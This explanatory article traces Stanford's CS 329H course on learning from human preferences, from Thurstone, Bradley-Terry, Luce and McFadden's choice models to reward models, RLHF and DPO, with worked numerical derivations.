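# How Stanford's CS 329H traces preference models from psychometrics to RLHF

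## What is CS 329H, and why does it begin with theories of choice?

CS 329H, "Machine Learning from Human Preferences", is a Stanford graduate course in computer science. It teaches methods for building systems that learn people's preferences from their choices, so that nobody has to write down the goal in advance. Chatbots are the best-known example. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. The formulas behind this training come from psychology, statistics and economics, and the earliest of this work dates from 1927. The course teaches that older theory first and language-model training some weeks later.

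In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of the course's first run, Koyejo (2023) gave several reasons to learn from people. Some goals, such as being funny, are hard to put into a formula, and judging a result is often easier than describing the ideal one. The people affected are also best placed to define helpfulness and fairness. Koyejo warned the class the same day that this approach picks up human biases, such as a preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

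### From one lecture to a full unit

Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, taught the first run of CS 329H in autumn 2023 and spent a single class on the theory of choice. That class, an 80-minute lecture on 2 October, covered preference models, starting with car purchases and drivers' choice of route and ending with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method of training language models that was then a few months old. The only other ordinary lectures were an introduction and a closing session on open questions. In the remaining weeks, students presented papers on human biases, active learning and other topics, and guests gave talks. The guests ranged from marketing professors to Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, who spoke on language models. Each student also had to write up notes for two classes, but there was no homework or exam.

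A year later the course looked more like a taught subject. Koyejo taught it with Sang Truong, a doctoral student, and the slide list in Koyejo and Truong (2024), in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, has two decks on choice models right after the introduction. Stanford University gave individual preference models two lectures, on 25 and 30 September, and covered "aggregated" models in a separate lecture on 7 October, through social choice theory (the study of voting and other collective decisions) and game theory. The separation is sensible because how one person chooses is a different problem from how to combine the choices of many people who disagree, and economists have a different body of theory for each. Oddly, given the course's later shape, no session title in 2024 mentioned DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is older than DPO and the better-known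 method of training language models on comparisons.

CS 329H almost certainly ran in autumn 2025, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2026 Stanford University listed it among Koyejo's autumn courses, alongside a spring course on AI measurement. That spring course appears under 2026 in Truong's teaching list, Stanford University's *Services*, so the listing most likely covers the academic year 2025–26. Truong also dates the CS 329H teaching fellowship to 2023–2026. Koyejo and Truong are therefore the most likely staff for autumn 2026 as well. Andreas Haupt, their co-author on the course textbook, appears that year as one of seven guest lecturers.

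The autumn 2026 schedule, in Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), has eighteen sessions, with an introduction at one end and a summary at the other. Five units lie between them:

- **Foundation** (three sessions): choice data and the Bradley-Terry model, which is the standard formula for paired comparisons; random utility models and "axiomatizations"; factor models.
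- **Learning** (six sessions): estimating preferences from data, picking the most informative questions to ask, RLHF and DPO.
- **Action** (three sessions): making decisions while still unsure what people want.
- **Inversion** (two sessions): working back from what people do to what they want, when the style of an answer or the limits of human reasoning get in the way.
- **Aggregation** (two sessions): impossibility theorems about voting, and fairness.

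This version of the course introduces the Bradley-Terry model on 28 September and random utility on 30 September, but doesn't reach RLHF until 19 October. DPO follows on 21 October. This version also drops the seminar format. Half the grade still comes from a project, but closed-book quizzes and oral exams make up the rest, and students lose marks if they skip too many of the weekly fifteen-minute interviews conducted by an AI.

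Some of the new units trace back to complaints that Koyejo made in the first lecture of 2023. Koyejo said that researchers had done little work on whether human biases matter, and little on aggregation in machine learning. Koyejo also said that work on language paid less attention to choosing its questions carefully than work in reinforcement learning or in active learning, where the system picks what to ask next. The 2026 schedule has whole units on the first two topics and sessions on the third.

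### The textbook

The course has a free online textbook, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo. All three work in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, which lists Koyejo as principal investigator, Haupt as a postdoctoral researcher and Truong as a PhD student. Haupt brings expertise in economics and holds a fellowship in both the computer science and economics departments, according to Stanford Data Science's *Andreas Haupt*. The book grew out of lecture notes from the 2023 and 2024 offerings of the course, and its acknowledgments thank 25 people for early contributions and feedback.

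The book has three parts. "Foundations" is a single chapter on models of choice, which the book treats as the base for every route through the material. "Learning" covers estimating preferences, choosing what to ask, and acting on the results. "Society" covers disagreement between people and then whose preferences should count, before a short concluding chapter. The book suggests spending about two weeks of a ten-week term on the first chapter.

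Warning boxes throughout the textbook mark the assumptions behind each method and where they break down. The notes for instructors recommend treating these boxes as "first-class content", on the grounds that knowing when a model fails matters as much as knowing when it works. The same notes are a little at odds with this advice, because they mark the "Beyond Bradley-Terry" sections of Chapter 1, which cover alternatives to the standard model, as optional. Stanford University's *Teaching Materials* include slides for all six main chapters but problem sets only for the first four, so the two chapters on society have none. An instructor short of time could easily teach the formulas and skip much of the criticism.

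### The reason for starting with choice

In 2023 and 2024, Stanford University justified the course by saying that existing approaches were "largely reinvented independently in each subfield", with few connections between them. The course would teach the foundations from first principles and then draw those connections. The 2026 wording is milder. Stanford calls the foundations "scattered" and refers to "six fields that rarely talk", but lists only five: psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits), discrete choice, reinforcement learning, information retrieval and normative theory.

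The slides contain some possible examples of reinvention, which none of these descriptions gives. In *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo (2023) told students that "utility" in choice models is the same thing as "reward" in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Koyejo also matched the economists' model of choosing one option from several with the standard machine-learning model for sorting items into classes. The usual model of rankings has at least three names: Plackett-Luce, rank-ordered logit and exploded logit.

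Duplicate names like these show that the fields had drifted apart. They are weaker evidence of independent reinvention, since a field that borrows a formula and renames it also creates a duplicate name. The clearest documented case of independent reinvention came well before modern machine learning. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the model in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

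Stanford University's *Conclusion*, the textbook's last chapter, gives a more practical reason for teaching the older theory, which it calls "not merely historical context". This reason holds whether or not anyone reinvented the theory. Each formula carries assumptions about how people choose. The standard one, for instance, implies that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Someone who learned the formula only as a line of code in a training program would have no reason to suspect the assumption was there, let alone check it.

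A separate textbook on RLHF teaches the subject in a different order. Its first chapter, Manning's *Introduction*, goes straight to the steps of the training method. The book waits until chapter ten to discuss what a preference is and what economics, psychology and philosophy have to do with it. This order gets practitioners to working code sooner, but they build the whole system before asking what its data measure.

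### The basic ideas, with one example

In an exercise from Koyejo's 2023 lecture, students modelled their own choice of class. Suppose a student has room for one more course and must pick either CS 329H or CS 229, Stanford's general course on machine learning. This is a **paired comparison**, a single choice between two options. An observer sees only which course the student picks.

Choice theorists explain the pick by supposing that each course has a **utility** for the student, a number representing how much the student values it. Nobody can observe this number. It may depend on things an observer can measure, such as the workload or lecture time, and on things the observer cannot, such as the student's mood or a friend's remark. Because of these unmeasured influences, the model can only give a **choice probability**, such as a 73% chance that the student takes CS 329H.

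The **logistic function** is the most common way to get from utilities to that probability. Take the utility of CS 329H, subtract the utility of CS 229, and call the gap *d*. The probability of choosing CS 329H is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where e is the constant 2.718…. On a graph this is an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If CS 229 is ahead by 1, the chance of choosing CS 329H falls to 27%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to the utility of every course would change no prediction, and a utility of 4 means nothing by itself.

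In practice, researchers run the calculation backwards, observing choices and inferring utilities from them. If 73 students in 100 pick CS 329H over CS 229, the gap in utility is about 1. Suppose CS 229 then beats CS 221, the introductory course on artificial intelligence, by the same margin. The two gaps add up to 2, and the model predicts that 88% of students would choose CS 329H over CS 221, although nobody has asked them to compare the two. The approach is useful with limited data because a modest number of comparisons yields predictions for every pair, but it assumes that a single number per course captures what matters about it.

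The example moved from one student to a hundred. Koyejo introduced utility through one person's repeated choices, and later in the lecture pointed out that most machine-learning applications pool many people's answers. A result of 73 in 100 could come from a hundred students who all lean slightly towards CS 329H, or from 73 who are set on it and 27 who would never take it. The logistic formula gives the same utility gap in both cases.

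It also matters how researchers collect the choices. Enrolment records show **revealed preference**, what people chose when the choice was real. Survey answers to "which of these would you take?" show **stated preference**, what people choose under experimental conditions. Koyejo's lecture weighed the two. Revealed preferences can be more accurate, because people do not always respond well to hypothetical questions. But records cover only the options that people faced. Enrolment records cannot show the demand for a course that Stanford has never offered, whereas researchers can at least ask about it in a survey.

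RLHF applies the same reasoning to a language model's answers. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, generates two answers to the same prompt, and asks a person which is better. Stanford University's *Glossary* for the textbook describes three steps: collect many such comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model is a second neural network that gives any answer a single score, which is equivalent to the utility of a course in the student example. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Comparisons from paid raters are stated preferences by Koyejo's definition, because a rater picks the better answer to somebody else's question and does not have to rely on it.

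### The lineage in dates

The older models are still a live subject in statistics. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, survey new theory for very large sets of comparisons and include the alignment of machine-learning systems with human preferences among the applications. The main works in the line are these. (Koyejo's history slide gives Luce's 1959 book the title of McFadden's 1974 paper, a slip that could mislead anyone looking for either.)

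- **1927:** The psychologist L. L. Thurstone publishes the law of comparative judgment, a way to place items on a scale from people's comparisons of them.
- **1952:** Bradley and Terry publish the model of paired comparisons that now bears their names.
- **1959:** The psychologist R. Duncan Luce publishes *Individual Choice Behavior*, which derives choice probabilities from a single axiom.
- **1974:** The economist Daniel McFadden publishes "Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior", which links choices to the measurable features of the options.
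- **1975:** The statistician Robin Plackett publishes an analysis of full rankings, the other half of the Plackett-Luce model.
- **2017:** Paul Christiano and colleagues publish "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which trains a reward model on human comparisons.
- **2023:** Rafael Rafailov and colleagues publish "Direct Preference Optimization", which does without the separate reward model.

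## How did psychologists, statisticians and economists turn choices into numbers?

The logistic curve in the course-choice example is one way to infer utilities from choices. Thurstone published another in 1927. Later models differ from Thurstone's mainly in the noise around each utility and in the reasoning behind the formula.

An example with three options is enough to compare them. Suppose people prefer A to B two times out of three, B to C two times out of three, and A to C four times out of five.

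### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that a specimen's effect on the observer fluctuates. The most common effect marks the specimen's place on the scale. The standard deviation of the fluctuations, which he called the "discriminal dispersion", measures how ambiguous the specimen is. In each comparison, the observer picks the specimen with the stronger effect at that moment. This is already a **random utility model**, in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise and the person chooses the option with the highest total.

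If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, so does the difference between them. Write S₁ and S₂ for the two scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ for the dispersions, and r for the correlation between the two fluctuations in the same judgment. The difference then has mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. The observed proportion of wins gives x₁₂, the number of standard deviations by which that mean lies above zero. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives 1. Thurstone wrote out the general law in a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*:

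S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The correlation r can be positive because an observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, or negative because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse by contrast. Thurstone saw that the equations would be unsolvable if every pair had its own r, since each observed proportion would add an unknown. If the whole series shares a single r, the equations can be solved with five or more specimens, as five give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

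Thurstone went on to describe simpler cases for practical use. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every specimen the same dispersion, which then serves as the unit of measurement:

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

The factor is √2 because the difference between two independent fluctuations of variance 1 has variance 2. Conversely, the first specimen beats the second with probability Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. In the example, a win rate of two in three puts A 0.61 above B and B 0.61 above C. These gaps add up to 1.22, so the model predicts that A beats C 80.6% of the time, close to the 80% observed.

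Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. He expected a version with slightly unequal dispersions to be more useful. In its textbook's glossary, Stanford nevertheless defines the Thurstone model by the Case V formula.

In the 1927 paper, Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the scale's definition when there was a single observer, since a mental scale has no spacing until somebody defines it. For a group of judges, it was an assumption that could be false, though Thurstone thought it safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". Pooled data from people who disagree may well fail that condition.

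### Bradley and Terry's weights, and Zermelo's

Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive weight, w, and set the probability that option i beats option j at

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce the example exactly. A beats B with probability 4/6, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5.

Bradley (1982) recalled in *Paired Comparisons* that the work grew out of taste testing. Tasters judge more easily when they have only a few samples at a time and their senses do not tire. In an example from the 1952 work, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The first judge's choices gave the diets weights of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. The second judge's gave 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, so the first judge's least favourite diet was the second's favourite. Pooling their answers gave weights of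 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, with no statistically significant difference between the diets. Pooling therefore hid a disagreement between the judges that was itself statistically significant.

As in the course example, the fitted model can also predict choices between pairs that nobody has compared. Bradley reanalysed a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons but none between the third version and the fourth. Tasters had compared both with the other two versions, so the model could still estimate their weights, 0.229 and 0.143, which imply that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time. This works as long as some chain of comparisons links every option to every other. In Bradley's experience of food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

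Zermelo had used the same formula for chess. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where they had not all met equally often, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013). He did this by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s (David and Edwards, *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, 2001).

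The course textbook mixes up these two histories. Its conclusion describes the Bradley-Terry model as "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players", but the work on chess was Zermelo's. The title of Bradley and Terry's paper begins "Rank analysis of incomplete block designs". Incomplete block designs are experiments in which each block of trials includes only some of the treatments, in this case two.

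Bradley and Terry added a step that Zermelo had missed. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes their advice to take logarithms of the weights, which puts the options on a linear scale. A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so their utilities are the logarithms 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Dividing the top and bottom of wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) by wᵢ then gives the logistic function of the difference between the two options' utilities.

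### How much the shape of the noise matters

With a utility gap of 1, the probability of choosing the higher-utility option is 0.73 under Bradley-Terry and 0.76 under Thurstone's model with unit variances. Most of that difference comes from the units. The noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.81 under Bradley-Terry and 1.41 under Thurstone, so the same gap is larger relative to the noise in Thurstone's model.

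Once each model has its own scale, the two are hard to tell apart. In the example, their probabilities for A against C differ by just over half a percentage point, and detecting that difference would take at least 20,000 comparisons of that pair. Bradley also reported very similar results from the two models in applications, including a comparison of typewriter carbon papers.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models diverge when one option is far ahead of the other. Suppose eight options are ranked so that each beats the one below it two-thirds of the time. The last beats the first about 0.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry but 0.13% under Thurstone, because large deviations are rarer in a normal distribution than in a logistic one. The choice of model therefore matters most for upsets, on which researchers usually have the least data.

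### Luce's axiom and the fixed weights

Bradley and Terry arrived at their formula by extending the obvious treatment of two options. Luce derived it in 1959 from a general condition on choice, which also covers menus of three or more. Let T be the full set of options, S a smaller menu taken from it, and P_S(i) the probability of choosing i from S. **Luce's choice axiom** requires that

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S).

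The probability of picking i from the short menu equals the probability of picking i from the full menu, given that the option picked is also on the short menu. In the example, people offered all three options choose A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. If C is removed, the axiom gives A a probability of (4/7) / (6/7), or 2/3, as before.

The fixed weights follow in one step. Let each option's weight be its probability on the full menu, multiplied by any positive constant. The constant cancels from the top and bottom of the axiom, and what remains is

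P_S(i) = wᵢ / (sum of wₖ over every option k in S).

With two options in S, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)** follows as well. Dividing the probability of i by that of j removes the sum, so that

P_S(i) / P_S(j) = wᵢ / wⱼ

for every menu S that contains both. The odds of A against B are 2 to 1 whether or not C is on offer.

Luce justified the axiom by imagining a choice in two stages. Someone first narrows the options to a shortlist and then picks from it, and for a simple decision the shortlist should not affect the final odds. Here A wins with probability 6/7 × 2/3 through the shortlist of A and B, and 5/7 × 4/5 through the shortlist of A and C, both of which equal 4/7. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* recounts, Luce accepted that intermediate shortlists probably do affect the result in complex decisions, so the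 axiom had a limited scope from the start.

Paired comparisons can test part of IIA. If it holds, the odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C require odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. People whose choices pass this test could still violate IIA when choosing from larger menus, which paired comparisons don't include.

### McFadden's noise

Luce derived the formula without mentioning noise. McFadden connected it to random utility and let the fixed part of each utility depend on measurable features, such as the cost and duration of a journey. His work first appeared as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), thirteen years after Luce's book.

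Let option i have total utility Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ is fixed and the noise terms εᵢ are independent draws from the same **Gumbel distribution**. Statisticians use this distribution to model extreme values. Its curve is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side, and the probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

Now suppose that option i's total comes out at u. Option i wins if every other total is lower, and because the draws are independent, the probability of that is the product of exp(−e^(−(u − Vⱼ))) over all the other options j. Multiplying by the probability density of Uᵢ at u collects all the exponentials into one:

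e^(Vᵢ) · e^(−u) · exp(−e^(−u) · D), where D is the sum of e^(Vₖ) over all the options.

It remains to add this up over every possible u. Substituting t = e^(−u) turns the expression into e^(Vᵢ) times the integral of exp(−tD) from t = 0 to infinity, which is 1/D. The result is the **logit** formula:

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (sum of e^(Vₖ) over all the options).

This is Luce's rule with weights wᵢ = e^(Vᵢ). Utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 give back 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

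Conversely, Luce's axiom implies Gumbel noise under a technical condition called translation completeness. McFadden showed this in 1974, according to the University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), which call the distribution Weibull. The proof needs menus of three or more options, because with pairs alone other noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Anyone who fits a logit model to larger menus therefore assumes IIA, whether they started from Luce's axiom or from Gumbel noise. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise satisfies IIA only approximately.

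### Rankings as repeated choice

The **Plackett-Luce model** treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best option from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. The ranking A, B, C requires A to win against both of the others and then B to win against C:

4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%.

For any number of options, the formula multiplies one such fraction for each position in the ranking. Each fraction is the weight of the chosen option divided by the total weight of the options still available. The ranking probabilities agree with the paired probabilities. The three rankings that place A above B have probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 2/3, the probability of choosing A over B when they are the only two options.

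Koyejo's slide dates this model to "Plackett and Luce in 1970s", which is right for Plackett, but Luce's part dates from 1959. Goodman and Nguyen, who derive Luce's choice axiom from a different starting point, note that the ranking formula also rests on a second assumption, Luce's "Ranking Postulate", which treats ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining option.

The restriction matters because people could just as well build a ranking from the bottom. If they repeatedly pick the worst remaining option, with probabilities that agree with the same paired comparisons, the ranking B, A, C has a probability of 19%, compared with 23% when they start from the top. Researchers who ask for rankings would therefore benefit from knowing which way their respondents work.

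### What choices can reveal about utility

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no prediction, as the course example showed. This is equivalent to multiplying all the weights by the same number, so Bradley and Terry fixed the scale by making the weights sum to 1. Under their model, the data determine the utilities except for this constant, provided that the comparisons link all the options and no group of options wins every comparison with the rest.

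In the 2023 lecture, Koyejo suggested a much larger freedom, writing on a slide that utility "may be invariant to monotonic transformations", meaning any change that keeps the options in the same order. This fails for the fixed utilities in the example, because how often one option is chosen over another depends on the size of the gap between their utilities. Doubling the utilities preserves the order but changes the weights to 16, 4 and 1, which raises the probability that A beats B from 2/3 to 4/5. Squaring the original utilities also preserves the order but raises that probability to 81%.

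The slide's claim holds in the narrower case where an increasing function is applied to the *total* utilities, noise included, because the same option always keeps the highest utility. Utility theory without noise also works this way, since it depends only on the order of the options.

If the spread of the noise is unknown, doubling both the utilities and the noise changes no prediction, which is why the textbook's glossary describes utilities as identified only "up to location/scale". Bradley-Terry fixes the spread in advance, which sets the unit but makes scores from different data sets hard to compare. If one group of raters is twice as erratic as another, the fitted gaps between options will be half as large even when both groups value the options the same way. Koyejo's slide recommends normalising scores before comparing them across data sets.

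Correlation is harder to recover. Thurstone's 1927 count of unknowns suggested that paired comparisons could not determine a separate correlation for every pair. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for normally distributed utilities. For any such model with three or more options, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pair.

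Suppose A, B and C have equal average utilities and equal variances. Every paired comparison is then 50–50, whatever the correlations between the utilities. If the utilities are independent, each option is the favourite of a third of the people. Suppose instead that A and B have a correlation of 0.8, so that people who like one tend to like the other, while C is independent of both. C is then the favourite of 43%, and A and B split the rest. No number of paired comparisons would reveal this change, but asking people to choose the best of the three would.

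Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved that this remedy works in general. Complete rankings of three options determine the averages and correlations, as do best-of-three choices combined with paired ones. This is plausible because the model has four free quantities for three options. Paired comparisons give only three frequencies, while the six possible rankings give five that can vary independently.

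The theorem requires fixing the scale's origin and unit by convention and removing any noise that affects all the options equally. If Thurstone's generous mood raises every option by the same amount, it therefore cannot be detected, even from rankings of three. Once this shared noise is removed, every option's utility must still be able to vary, and none can be an exact combination of the others.

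Estimation from a finite sample also requires every ranking of any three options to have at least some minimum probability, γ. The number of rankings needed then grows roughly as n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the error allowed in each estimate. Doubling the number of options or halving the allowed error therefore requires about four times as much data. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in either n or ε. However, the guarantee is of little use for planning a survey because it also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ cannot exceed 1/6, and even at that value the factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

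Modelling how tastes correlate is useful for predicting an individual's choices. In an example from MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, if tastes for independent and foreign films go together, a platform can use one choice to predict another. The standard logit model gives an unseen option the same average utility whatever the person has chosen before. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report that modelling the correlations improves personalised predictions on several real data sets.

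All of this depends on the normal distribution. Random utility models in general allow any mixture of preference orders in the population. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) shows that, as the number of options grows, a model that choice data can identify can include only a fraction of the possible orders that shrinks toward zero.

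## How do the old models reappear in reward models and DPO?

Koyejo told the class that utility in choice models is the same thing as reward in reinforcement learning. Reward models are indeed trained with a formula for estimating utilities, Bradley and Terry's.

### Reward models as Bradley-Terry models

Suppose a person compares two answers to a prompt x and prefers answer w, the winner, to answer l, the loser. The reward model gives them the scores r(x, w) and r(x, l). Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of this choice is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ is the logistic function. To fit the scores by maximum likelihood, take the logarithm of this probability and change its sign. The result is a quantity to minimise, which machine-learning researchers call a **loss**:

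loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), averaged over all the comparisons.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this loss to train a model that summarises Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The loss takes one line of code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that begins with the training steps. The usual reward model in that textbook is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

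Suppose A, B and C, with their weights of 4, 2 and 1, are now three answers to one prompt. If the reward model scores them at their utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, each vote for A over B adds 0.41 to the loss and each vote for B over A adds 1.10. When two-thirds of the votes between A and B go to A, this gap between their scores gives the lowest average loss.

Bradley and Terry estimated a separate score for each option, which would not work here. Each prompt has its own answers, often only two, and perhaps one person has compared them once. In that case the winner has won every comparison, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite. Separate scores also leave nothing to link the answers to one prompt with the answers to another. A neural network avoids this problem by computing the score from the text, so a comparison on one prompt also changes the scores on others. McFadden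 had done something similar on a small scale by making utility depend on measurable features. Koyejo's lecture slides recommend the same approach for choices whose context keeps changing, with a deep network as the utility function.

As in the older models, the zero point of the network's scores is undetermined. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 2, that is no evidence that people prefer the poem. Stiennon's team shifted all the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but this sets one constant for the whole data set and leaves the offsets between prompts undetermined.

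*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the same loss but collects data differently. People ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, whereas the Plackett-Luce model would treat it as eight successive choices. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. Keeping each ranking's pairs in one training step solved the problem.

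In the three-answer example, treating pairs as independent gives 18% of the probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. The win rate for each pair is still right if Plackett-Luce holds, so splitting a ranking into pairs overstates the amount of evidence more than it distorts the scores.

### What the RLHF papers cite

Citations can prove that later work borrowed from the old models, which a shared formula alone cannot do. The clearest are in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips of one or two seconds. They state that their loss follows the Bradley-Terry model and call it a special case of the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. They also compare rewards to chess ratings,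 but do not cite Thurstone, McFadden or Plackett.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the original model, the chance of picking the worse option falls towards zero as the gap between the options grows. The researchers thought people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is, so their version never gives either option more than a 95% chance of being picked.

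The link to the old models is harder to see in the first papers on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts. Their choice formula is Luce's rule, or equally McFadden's logit, with four options, but they cite none of the choice theorists. They preferred comparisons for a practical reason. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently and their scores drifted during training.

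Stiennon and colleagues returned to comparing pairs and credited the approach to "learning to rank", the branch of information retrieval that orders search results. Neither they nor the InstructGPT researchers cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, McFadden or Plackett. All three language-model papers cite the 2017 paper, and Paul Christiano co-wrote all four, so the formula probably reached language models through the 2017 paper.

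*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) returns to the older names, citing Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Plackett, but again neither Thurstone nor McFadden. The documented influences therefore come from statistics and Luce's psychology. The economists' version leads to the same formula, but nothing in these papers suggests that anyone took it from economics. Later, Tang and Feng, who work in operations research and business analytics, deliberately imported ranked choice models in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) to train language models on rankings and on choices among several answers.

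### The derivation of DPO

Choice theorists use utilities to describe and predict what people choose. RLHF also trains a language model to produce whatever scores well, so errors in the scores matter more. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect by optimising summaries more and more strongly against a reward model. People liked the summaries better at first and then less, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

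RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the **reference policy**, the language model before preference training. A **policy**, written π, is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

with both averages taken over answers y that the policy itself produces. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

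Sang Truong's slides for Koyejo's 2023 lecture derive DPO from this objective. As a numerical example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1.

Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π divided by π_ref · e^(r/β). That denominator does not add up to 1 over all the answers, so it is not yet a policy. Its sum is called Z(x), and in the example

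Z = 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.9.

Dividing by Z gives a proper policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z. The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, with probabilities 0.8/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.5/1.9, or about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

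This is Luce's rule again, with each answer's weight multiplied by its reference probability. People prefer A to B by two to one, but the trained model produces A only a third more often than B, because the reference model gave B a higher probability. A weaker penalty would let the model move further from the reference model. For example, halving β squares the weights of 4, 2 and 1 and raises A's probability to 65%.

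The formula for the best policy was not new. Ziegler and colleagues had stated it in 2019 and used it to check how close their own training came to the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction, to write the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over every answer the language model could possibly give. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels:

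P(A over B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))).

In the example, training multiplies A's probability by 2.105 and B's by 1.053. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.744 and 0.051, which differ by 0.693, the logarithm of 2. The odds of A over B are therefore 2 to 1, as they should be.

The final step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. This gives the DPO loss:

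−log σ(β log(π_θ(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π_θ(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))).

It is the reward-model loss with a log-ratio of policies in place of each score.

The formula for the best policy holds for any reward function, so only the substitution into the choice probability depends on Bradley-Terry. Rafailov and colleagues also carry out the substitution for Plackett-Luce, where Z cancels in the same way. Thurstone's Case V would also work, with the normal curve instead of the logistic one, because it too depends only on differences in utility. All these versions assume that everyone shares a single reward function, which is a problem when annotators disagree.

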